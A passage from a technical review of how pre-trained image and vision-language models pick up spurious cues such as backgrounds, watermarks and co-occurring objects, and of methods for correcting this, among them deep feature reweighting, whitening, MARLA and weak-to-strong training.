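They then tried a more natural bias, using photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. In the pre-training set, dogs appeared with people but cats never did. After fine-tuning on 485 cats and 485 dogs without people, the network was still highly sensitive to people in the picture, even when fine-tuning could change all its weights.

Finally, they looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. Adding a yellow disc to a picture makes an ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball". They fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes don't include tennis balls, and added the disc to every test picture. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards one of the ten classes, while those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch stayed almost evenly spread across the classes. A chain-link pattern and a hat had similar effects. Presumably the pre-trained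 network had features that respond to yellow discs, and nothing in CIFAR-10 trained it to suppress them.

These tests measure how sensitive a model is to a cue, not how much pre-training harms it overall. A fine-tuned model that misclassifies yellow discs can still be the more accurate choice if discs are rare in use. Most of the experiments used one small network, ResNet-18. In the yellow-square test, the other architectures were less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

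### When the reference data can correct the bias

A pre-trained model's bias is easier to remove if the fine-tuning data contain evidence against it. When Salman and colleagues added yellow squares at random to fine-tuning images of every class, full fine-tuning removed the network's sensitivity to the squares, but training only the final layer did not remove it completely.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much fine-tuning data this takes. They pre-trained one network to tell men from women, and three others on less gendered tasks, such as recognising hats. They then fine-tuned all four to recognise 11 other attributes of the faces in CelebA. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network reported an absent attribute.

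With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender network was more biased than the others on four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data or was harder to see than gender. The extra bias disappeared after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. When data were scarce, training from scratch gave less biased but much less accurate results than either kind of pre-training.

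Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze most of the network. But the response to tennis balls also remained after full fine-tuning, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning data probably matter too. CelebA has many men and women with and without each attribute, so fine-tuning on it can correct a misleading link to gender, whereas CIFAR-10 has nothing that would correct a misleading response to a yellow disc.

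One result fits neither explanation. Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using mostly old men and young women. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 10,000 faces balanced by age and gender, and some of the bias remained. Pre-training and fine-tuning used the same task, which may have made the bias harder to remove.

### A shortcut in web data

Large web collections contain spurious features too. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, often the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar watermark on all of ImageNet's validation pictures, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

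The watermark raised the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP models on cartons by 12 to 16 points, even though they had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this means six to eight more pictures classified correctly. On carton pictures, the watermark also raised the average probability of "carton" by 12 to 14 percentage points in two models trained on LAION, but by less than 2 in one trained on OpenAI's own collection. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, which probably explains the response.

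The watermark lowered CLIP's overall accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, compared with 27 for ResNet-50. A web-trained model can therefore have a spurious feature but depend on it less than a model trained on ImageNet alone.

### Does a larger model rely less on spurious features?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures with text, from 16 families including CLIP, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. It used all of them zero-shot, so any bias came from pre-training.

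They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on the CelebA hair-colour task and UrbanCars. In the CelebA task, gender is the spurious feature. Li and colleagues designed UrbanCars to have two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, next to an object such as a stop sign or a cow. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks.

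In the UrbanCars training set, the background and the other object in the picture each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both are misleading in 0.25% of the pictures (20 of 8,000). When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this set, its accuracy was 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as the training set. It was 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were. The 194 models were never trained on these pictures, so testing them on UrbanCars shows whether associations from the web, such as cows with pickup trucks, mislead them.

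The table gives *Spearman correlations*, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

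Larger models did better on ImageNet and CelebA, but size was almost useless for predicting worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy wasn't a much better predictor. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

Model size helped least on pictures where both the background and the object were misleading. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.16 on those pictures, compared with 0.52 on pictures where both matched the car. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in the two groups, at 0.54 and 0.53. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer.

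### Comparing models that differ only in size

Large models often have more or better training data than small ones, so a correlation with model size can be due to the data instead. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 groups of models in which every model had the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the model divides a picture), but a different number of parameters. They compared every pair within each group, 26 pairs in total.

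| Test | Average change with the larger model | Larger model better | Larger model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA worst group | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars worst group | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

On CelebA, the correlation with size is clearly positive, but the matched comparisons are slightly negative. Both can be correct if larger models also tend to be trained on better data. Suppose a small and a medium model trained on poor data score 50% and 49%, while a medium and a large model trained on good data score 80% and 79%. Across all four, larger models tend to score higher, but with the data held fixed, the larger model is always a point worse. The correlation can help someone choose among existing models with no other information, while the matched comparisons are closer to showing what happens when a developer enlarges a model without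 changing its data.

The matched groups also contain only 29 of the 194 models, and all 29 score above 78% on CelebA's worst group. So they can't show whether size helps weaker models, which may account for much of the correlation.

The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size does harm. Individual changes range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, so the standard error of the average would be nearly 5 points even if the 26 comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the same models appear in several pairs. The loss is also concentrated in two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine comparisons average a loss of about 15 points. The other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. The safest conclusion is that size doesn't reliably help on this test.

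The wording of the descriptions matters too. When the study used the 80 templates that are standard for ImageNet, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is unlikely to be chance with 194 models. Some errors may also come from how the study described the classes. It described country cars as trucks, jeeps and pickups, but the appendix to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) shows that they also include minivans and sport utility vehicles. A model that mistook a minivan for a compact car would lose accuracy even if it ignored the background.

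### Better data, or just different models?

Sarridis and colleagues found that the size and quality of the training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did. Their main example of the effect of quality compares two datasets of 2 to 2.5 billion captioned images. Models trained on the carefully filtered DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%.

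They attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two sets of models also differ in design, and the makers of DFNDR-2B did more than filter it. Other pairs show no such gap. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered data gave far better results on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). Curation can probably help, but the benefit depends on what the filter removes and which bias the test measures.

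The study can't test the rule of thumb directly, because without fine-tuned models or models trained from scratch on the task, it can't measure how much robustness pre-training adds. It also has only two tests of bias, which differ in more than the number of spurious features. CelebA has real photographs of faces, while UrbanCars has artificial scenes, so we can't be sure that the second spurious feature is what makes size less useful.

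In other tests, larger models were less affected by spurious features. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (Wang, Lin and Chen, 2024) tested CLIP models on photographs of animals against common and unusual backgrounds. The models were less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, but more parameters and better data both reduced the problem. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP models could tell pictures of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue for it, and larger models were consistently better.

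Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests define reliance on a cue. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a drop in accuracy on the animal photographs doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on the background, and that high accuracy doesn't prove that it used the animal.

### Spurious cues in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far more varied data than classifiers do. Nobody can list all the correlations in such data, so researchers have to search for the ones that affect the models' answers.

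Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated this search. For each kind of object, their method works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with the object, and discard unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
2. Use an object detector to rank pictures by how clearly they show each of these cues.
3. Take the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking, and ask the model whether the object is present, using three different wordings.
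4. Keep the cue with the largest difference between the two ends.

The method measures how often the model misses the object in pictures that contain it but lack the cue, and how often the cue makes the model detect the object in pictures that don't contain it. For example, a bird feeder made one model detect birds that weren't there.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model classified the object as present, first with the cue and then without it. The results are averages over 100 ImageNet classes and the COCO classes.

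| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 → 91.7 | 95.3 → 80.1 | 12.1 → 0.5 | 13.5 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 → 83.3 | 96.9 → 86.4 | 18.8 → 1.9 | 6.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 → 72.9 | 95.0 → 80.0 | 9.0 → 0.5 | 18.1 → 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 → 77.3 | 95.6 → 79.6 | 18.4 → 1.0 | 21.8 → 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 → 83.8 | 88.0 → 67.6 | 5.2 → 0.2 | 11.2 → 1.4 |

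Every model missed more objects without the cue, and reported objects that weren't there at least about five times as often with it. Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, still had the problem. Its gaps were smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO and larger on ImageNet, but the gaps can't be used to rank the two models because the method selects different cues for each.

Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect, though Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps were larger than those from random rankings. Pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons. The false reports avoid that problem, but some of the "absent" objects may be there, because ImageNet normally labels only one object per picture. The researchers dropped three COCO classes because their labels were incomplete in this way.

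At least part of the bias seems to come from the component that processes the picture. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on that component's output alone, accuracy still fell by an average of about 6 points without the cue, similar to Qwen2-VL's drop on the same pictures. Telling the models about the misleading cues did little to close the accuracy gaps.

### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations by starting from a model's mistakes instead of from likely cues. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then identified 1,717 of these errors as possible results of spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, an umbrella in the picture leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy, although the sun is visibly shining.

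To check these cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each question, keeping the right answer the same. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three leading models. This left 124 questions, each with a different spurious correlation.

None of the 15 models they tested scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, although guessing would give 40.7%. The scores are this low partly because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and models that share its weaknesses will also score below chance. On the generated pictures with the cue, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Selecting GPT-4o's errors has less effect on the scores for these pictures, but the ordinary questions are different and may be easier, so the 35.5-point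 gap doesn't measure the effect of the cue alone.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to resist spurious correlations in general. They fine-tuned two models on about 80% of the correlations and tested them on the rest. The 80% includes the correlations they used to choose when to stop training. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five different splits of the correlations.

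| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original pictures with a misleading cue | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with a misleading cue | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
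| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on some correlations clearly helped with others. Each test used only about 25 original pictures, but gains of around 40 points are too large for the small sample to explain. Training on ordinary questions alone helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all, so the benefit didn't come simply from practice with the format.

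The gain came with a loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer those questions. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models a new shortcut. In every generated training picture, the most prominent cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could improve by learning to reject the obvious answer. It would then make more mistakes on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the same kinds of question, but with cues that point to the correct answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

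## What helps when the training data are biased?

If a spurious feature is useful on the reference data, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to use it, and a better pre-trained model usually doesn't prevent this. Developers can give more weight to examples that don't fit the spurious pattern, replace the data with a smaller unbiased set, or limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pre-trained state. Each of these can be combined with pre-training, which may still help with inputs that the reference data lack.

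### Reweighting the final layer

*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, retrains only the final layer of a network. It assumes that the network has learned features of both the animal and the setting, and that the final layer gives the setting too much weight. It has four steps:

1. Train or fine-tune a network on the reference data in the usual way.
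2. Take a separate set of examples, labelled for both the class and the spurious feature, and sort them into groups such as "cats outdoors".
3. Freeze every layer except the last.
4. Retrain the last layer so that each group counts equally.

For step 4, the original method draws many random subsets with equal numbers of examples from each group, trains a final layer on each subset and averages the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead use all the examples at once, weighted so that every group has the same total weight.

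In the earlier example of 40 photographs, logistic regression gave the ears a weight of 1.10 and the setting a weight of 2.20. The setting was misleading in only four photographs. When the groups are weighted equally, each of those four counts as much as nine of the others. The setting then matches the label in half of the weighted data, so its best weight is zero, while the ears keep their weight of 1.10. The new classifier is 75% accurate whether or not the correlation reverses, while the old one was 90% accurate before the reversal and 10% accurate after it.

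Reweighting works here because it changes the loss, which determines how much weight the model gives the setting, whereas pre-training changes only where training starts. Reweighting also lowers accuracy by 15 points on the reference data, where the setting was informative.

### Combining reweighting with pre-training

If pre-training fixes poor extrapolation and DFR fixes bias, the two should correct different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a dataset of satellite images where a model may face both problems. They measured accuracy on the later images, in the region where it was lowest. They adapted a pre-trained CLIP network by linear probing and then full fine-tuning.

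Pre-training and DFR each gave some effective robustness over networks trained from scratch, and combining them gave more than either alone. An image counts as corrected if the baseline network usually got it wrong and the improved network usually got it right over 64 training runs. The images that pre-training corrected had little overlap with those that DFR corrected, and the combination corrected most of the images in each set. If the two methods had just made the network better in general, they would probably have corrected many of the same borderline images.

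DFR may have helped with extrapolation too, because it retrained the final layer on a validation set from outside the reference distribution. The benefit of pre-training seems to depend on the model, since networks pre-trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness on this dataset.

In a second experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues controlled both problems directly. They gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures a tint specific to their class and the other 20% a random tint. In the shifted data, every picture had a random tint and a black border six pixels wide. To remove the bias, they trained on pictures that all had random tints, which a developer could rarely do in practice.

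Pre-training and unbiased tints each gave some effective robustness. Combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted pictures, though not the highest effective robustness. The pictures that the two methods corrected overlapped more than on WILDS-FMoW, probably because every shifted picture had both an unfamiliar border and a misleading tint. Many pictures were still corrected by only one of the two methods.

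### A small debiased dataset

Removing every misleading correlation from a large dataset can be impractical. But if pre-training already helps the model handle varied inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, and a small dataset is easier to clean.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on the CelebA hair-colour task. They built sets of 64 pictures as follows:

1. Choose 32 pictures of women from CelebA.
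2. Use an image-editing model to give each woman the opposite hair colour. Blond hair becomes brown or black, chosen at random, because the instruction to make it "non-blond" gave inconsistent results.
3. Keep the edit only within the hair, so that the face and background stay the same.
4. Train on the 32 originals and the 32 edited copies together.

Each woman appears once as blond and once as not blond, so her age, face and background say nothing about the label.

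A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole CelebA training set had very little effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. The same model fine-tuned on just 64 of the edited pictures had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. This result is an average over 64 random selections of pictures, so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pictures were also more robust than their accuracy would predict, but they were much less accurate, even with many more pictures.

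The training set contains no men, but blond men are one of the groups in the worst-group score. To measure how well the models extrapolated to men, the researchers compared accuracy on men with accuracy on women, weighting blond and non-blond people equally. For networks trained from scratch, the two accuracies followed a linear trend. The pre-trained model was above that line, so it extrapolated to men better than would be expected of a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women.

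Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that a simpler set of 64 unedited pictures of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model, though editing was more effective. A model can't learn from pictures of women alone that men have dark hair. Editing also removes other correlations, such as a link between hair colour and age.

Some of the benefit may come from how little the model was trained. The CLIP model started as a working zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond". Fine-tuning it for 16 passes through 64 pictures, all in one batch, took 16 updates, while 16 passes through the full training set take about 5,000 to 41,000, depending on the batch size. The small dataset therefore left the model much closer to its zero-shot state. Fine-tuning the same model for 16 updates on 64 ordinary CelebA pictures would show how much the debiasing contributed.

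### Staying close to the pre-trained model

As the tint experiment showed, light fine-tuning can preserve some of a zero-shot model's resistance to bias, but usually with lower accuracy on both the reference and the shifted pictures.

Linear probing before full fine-tuning is meant to protect pre-trained features, not to correct for biased data. A new final layer starts with random weights, and the large early updates can distort useful features in the layers below. Training the final layer first avoids this, but that layer learns from the same biased data, so it already relies on the spurious feature when full fine-tuning begins. This probably explains why probing first gave no extra robustness to the in-support shifts.

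*Weight averaging* fine-tunes the model fully and then mixes its weights with those of the zero-shot model:

w_mix = (1 − α)·w_zero-shot + α·w_fine-tuned

Here α is the share of the fine-tuned model in the mix. Developers can instead average the two models' predictions, but that requires running both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that mixing can help against dataset bias because one of the models is independent of the biased data. They base this on earlier work and did not test it themselves.

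Suppose the zero-shot model in the example of 40 photographs has a weight of 2 on the ears and none on the setting. Mixing it with the fine-tuned model gives:

| Fine-tuned share, α | Weight on ears | Weight on setting | Accuracy on reference data | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

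The model switches abruptly from using the ears to using the setting at α ≈ 0.65, because both features have only two values. Real pictures vary in how clearly they show the animal, so accuracy should change more gradually with α. A mixture could rely on the animal when it is clear and on the setting only when it isn't. In some of the earlier work, mixing improved robustness without lowering reference accuracy.

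Choosing α is difficult without shifted data, because accuracy on biased reference data favours the fine-tuned model. A developer who relied on that accuracy in the table would pick an α of 0.75 or more. Mixing also can't remove a bias that the zero-shot model learned in pre-training.

### When there are almost no exceptions

Most methods for correcting bias need labels for the spurious feature, at least on a validation set, and enough examples that break the correlation to learn from. Developers in fields such as medicine may have neither. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) imitates this situation by cutting most of its datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images each. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

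The table compares three of the five methods tested, using the correct group labels where a method needs them. *Group DRO*, from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss. *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) edits pictures until the network changes its answer. If a teacher decides that the true class has not changed, the edited picture is added to the training set with its original label. The table shows per cent accuracy, averaged over the four groups.

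| Task, with the spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square (brightness of the background) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or not (strength of a watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Tumour or not (hospital) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle (its size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

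DFR did little on the first three tasks. It retrained the final layer on 32 pictures, eight from each group, which the network had in most cases already memorised. The loss on these pictures was close to zero, so reweighting it changed almost nothing. The follicle task had 93 pictures per group, and the network started with 81.6% accuracy on them, so there were errors to learn from.

The comparison puts DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using pictures that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that no method would get extra data. CFKD, by contrast, had help from a teacher, which a developer would have to supply. The teacher was a second network that was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert. Even with this help, CFKD brought no improvement on another version of the tumour task, where only one group was rare.

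All the networks started from random weights, so the study can't show how these methods work with pre-training. Tu and colleagues' results on language suggest that a pre-trained model might do better with eight exceptions, but it can also memorise them.

### Misleading validation scores

Two validation pictures per group are too few to choose between models. A model that is right on 60% of a rare group has a 36% chance of getting both pictures right. If a developer tries ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is about 99%. A model that is right on 90% of the group still has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong.

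P-ClArC, one of the methods in the study, finds a direction in the network's features that represents the spurious feature and removes it at a chosen layer. On one version of the hair-colour task, applying P-ClArC at layer 1 gave the highest validation score, but applying it at layer 6 gave the highest accuracy on the large test set. On several tasks, worse group labels led to better test results, which suggests that chance played a large part in the choice of model.

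Group labels are hard to obtain automatically. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which maps the parts of each picture that influenced the network and clusters similar maps. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. On the hair-colour task, it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender. On the smiling task, only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. The researchers usually had to pick out the clusters by eye, which is harder for someone who doesn't know what the spurious feature is.

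Developers who expect a spurious correlation in their training data can gain more from adding a few dozen examples that break it than from searching longer over methods and settings. They need such examples in the validation set as much as in the training set.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Published comparisons don't settle which method to use. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published worst-group accuracies for a large set of methods. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts. Across all the methods, results on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

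They propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind. Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. And benchmarks in which the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. To measure that difficulty, they compare an ordinary model with one whose training gave every group equal weight:

K = ln [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ]

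Both probabilities are for the test examples in the worst group. A large K means that reweighting makes the correct labels much more likely, so the spurious correlation was very harmful. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was −0.47 for NICO++, so something other than a spurious correlation must cause most of the difficulty there. ImageNetBG, a test of objects on altered backgrounds, met none of the three requirements.

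Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They compared this with two simpler strategies:

| Dataset | Best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) | Best average over valid benchmarks (resampling) | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
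| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs indoors and outdoors | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street, household objects | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But most of the differences are small, and the method chosen this way for MetaShift was nearly 8 points worse than resampling, which simply balances how often each kind of example appears in training. Averaged over the table, resampling is about half a point ahead. It was also among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks, together with Group DRO, group reweighting and a method that retrains the classifier. A developer with group labels can reasonably start with one of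 these and keep a more elaborate method only if it does clearly better on a large enough validation set.

### Whitening

Some newer methods don't use group labels. One from 2026 changes the features before training, and another from the same year corrects the model afterwards.

The first is for linear probing, where the final layer tends towards the max-margin solution, which favours features with large values. If a spurious feature is five times as large as a reliable one, the layer needs only a fifth of the weight to produce the same score, and this adds only one twenty-fifth as much to the squared length of the weight vector. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this advantage by *whitening* the features first. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them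 so that every direction has the same variance.

Their simulation resembled Puli and colleagues' experiment, but the spurious feature was five times as large as the reliable one and matched the label half the time in the test data. Ordinary logistic regression again used the spurious feature to fit most examples and the noise to fit the exceptions. After whitening, accuracy was almost perfect, even for the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, accuracy was lower but still far above the ordinary model's.

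Holstege and colleagues also derived the weights that whitening produces when there are more noise features than examples. With these weights and the simulation's settings, the reliable feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious one about 0.02. They found that whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks with real data, including when added to DFR.

Whitening helps when the spurious feature has the larger variance. If the reliable feature varies more, whitening removes a useful preference for it. Whitening can also enlarge meaningless directions that barely vary in the data. Adjusting the estimated variances reduces that risk, and this matters most when there are about as many features as examples.

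### Correcting the errors a model makes

The second method, MARLA, looks for patterns in a trained model's errors. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, train a model on 80% of the training data and apply the method to the remaining 20%:

1. Weight each example by e^(γ(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9.
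2. Find the few directions in which the features of the weighted examples vary most.
3. Train a small correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions.

Restricting the correction makes it harder for the model to memorise individual exceptions. Using held-out data also avoids the problem that weakened DFR in Delzer and Bender's study.

Without any group labels, even for choosing settings, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. The datasets included Waterbirds and CelebA, where training started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. On intensive-care records, worst-group accuracy was 6.1 points higher than with ordinary training. One risk is that the method gives extra weight to label errors, because wrongly labelled examples also get a low p.

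Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that methods that use group labels can fail when the list of groups is incomplete. However the data are divided into two or more groups, one of two things is true when a certain group is left out. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. A hospital that balances its data by age and sex could therefore make its model worse for patients with a rare form of a disease.

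### Learning from a weaker model's labels

When human labels are scarce, a strong pre-trained model may have to learn from a weaker model's labels. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weak "teacher" learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one, which a stronger "student" trains on. The student can do better than its teacher, and Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask whether it still does when the data contain a misleading correlation.

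The answer depends on how common the exceptions are in each dataset. Let η_ℓ be their share in the teacher's labelled data, η_u their share in the student's unlabelled data, and η_t their share in the test data. In a linear model with plenty of unlabelled data, where the teacher and student represent the spurious feature in unrelated ways, the errors are proportional to:

teacher: p + D(η_t − η_ℓ)²

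student: 1 + D(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here p measures how many dimensions the teacher uses for the spurious feature, and is at least 2. D measures how far the exceptions are from the other examples in the teacher's representation. The table uses p = 2, D = 20 and a balanced test set.

| Exceptions in the teacher's data | Exceptions in the student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
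| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 |

The student improves on the teacher most when the two shares are equal, even if both datasets are badly skewed. When the shares differ, the student improves less and can do worse than the teacher, as in the last row. Balancing only the unlabelled data can therefore make the student worse. A teacher trained on few outdoor cats will mislabel many of them, so adding outdoor cats to the unlabelled data means training the student on more wrong labels.

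Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with five kinds of pre-trained image model on four datasets, one of which pairs cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. They trained only the final layer of each model. When the teacher had learned from skewed data and the unlabelled data were equally skewed, the student outperformed the teacher on all four datasets. The improvement shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding exceptions to the unlabelled data helped.

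To fix this, they train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident. They also replace the usual loss, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The usual loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the new one never exceeds 1/q, so a wrong label does less damage when the student gives it a low probability.

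This second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, skew and model pair. The average relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 21% on Waterbirds and 8% on the cats and dogs. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, the confident examples included relatively few exceptions, so selecting them also made the student's data more like the teacher's.

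## How can one decide in advance whether a pre-trained model will help?

Pre-training usually raises accuracy on both the reference data and the shifted data, so developers seldom have a reason to avoid it. They need to know whether it will be enough or they must also correct a bias. How well they can judge this before training depends on the data they have.

| Available data | Question the developer can answer | How surely |
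|---|---|---|
| A description of the shift | Which failure is more likely? | Only in clear cases |
| Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution | How many of them are unlike the reference data? | Fairly well, but not whether they cause errors |
| A few hundred labelled inputs | Where do the errors fall, and does a candidate model reduce them? | To within a few percentage points |

### A description of the shift

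Suppose a hospital wants to use a tumour classifier that learned from other hospitals' slides. Before seeing any images, the developers can ask people who know both settings whether a pathologist would notice that a slide came from the new hospital. They can also ask whether anything that tends to accompany a tumour in the old slides, such as an ink mark, appears for other reasons in the new ones.

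If the slides look different, the developers should expect poor extrapolation and look for a model whose pre-training covered slides like theirs. If the ink has a different meaning, they should plan to collect examples that break the correlation, whichever model they choose.

These answers are only hints. Satellite images from later years are new in an obvious sense, yet networks pre-trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness to them, while a CLIP network had some. One couldn't have predicted that difference from a description of the shift.

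### Unlabelled inputs

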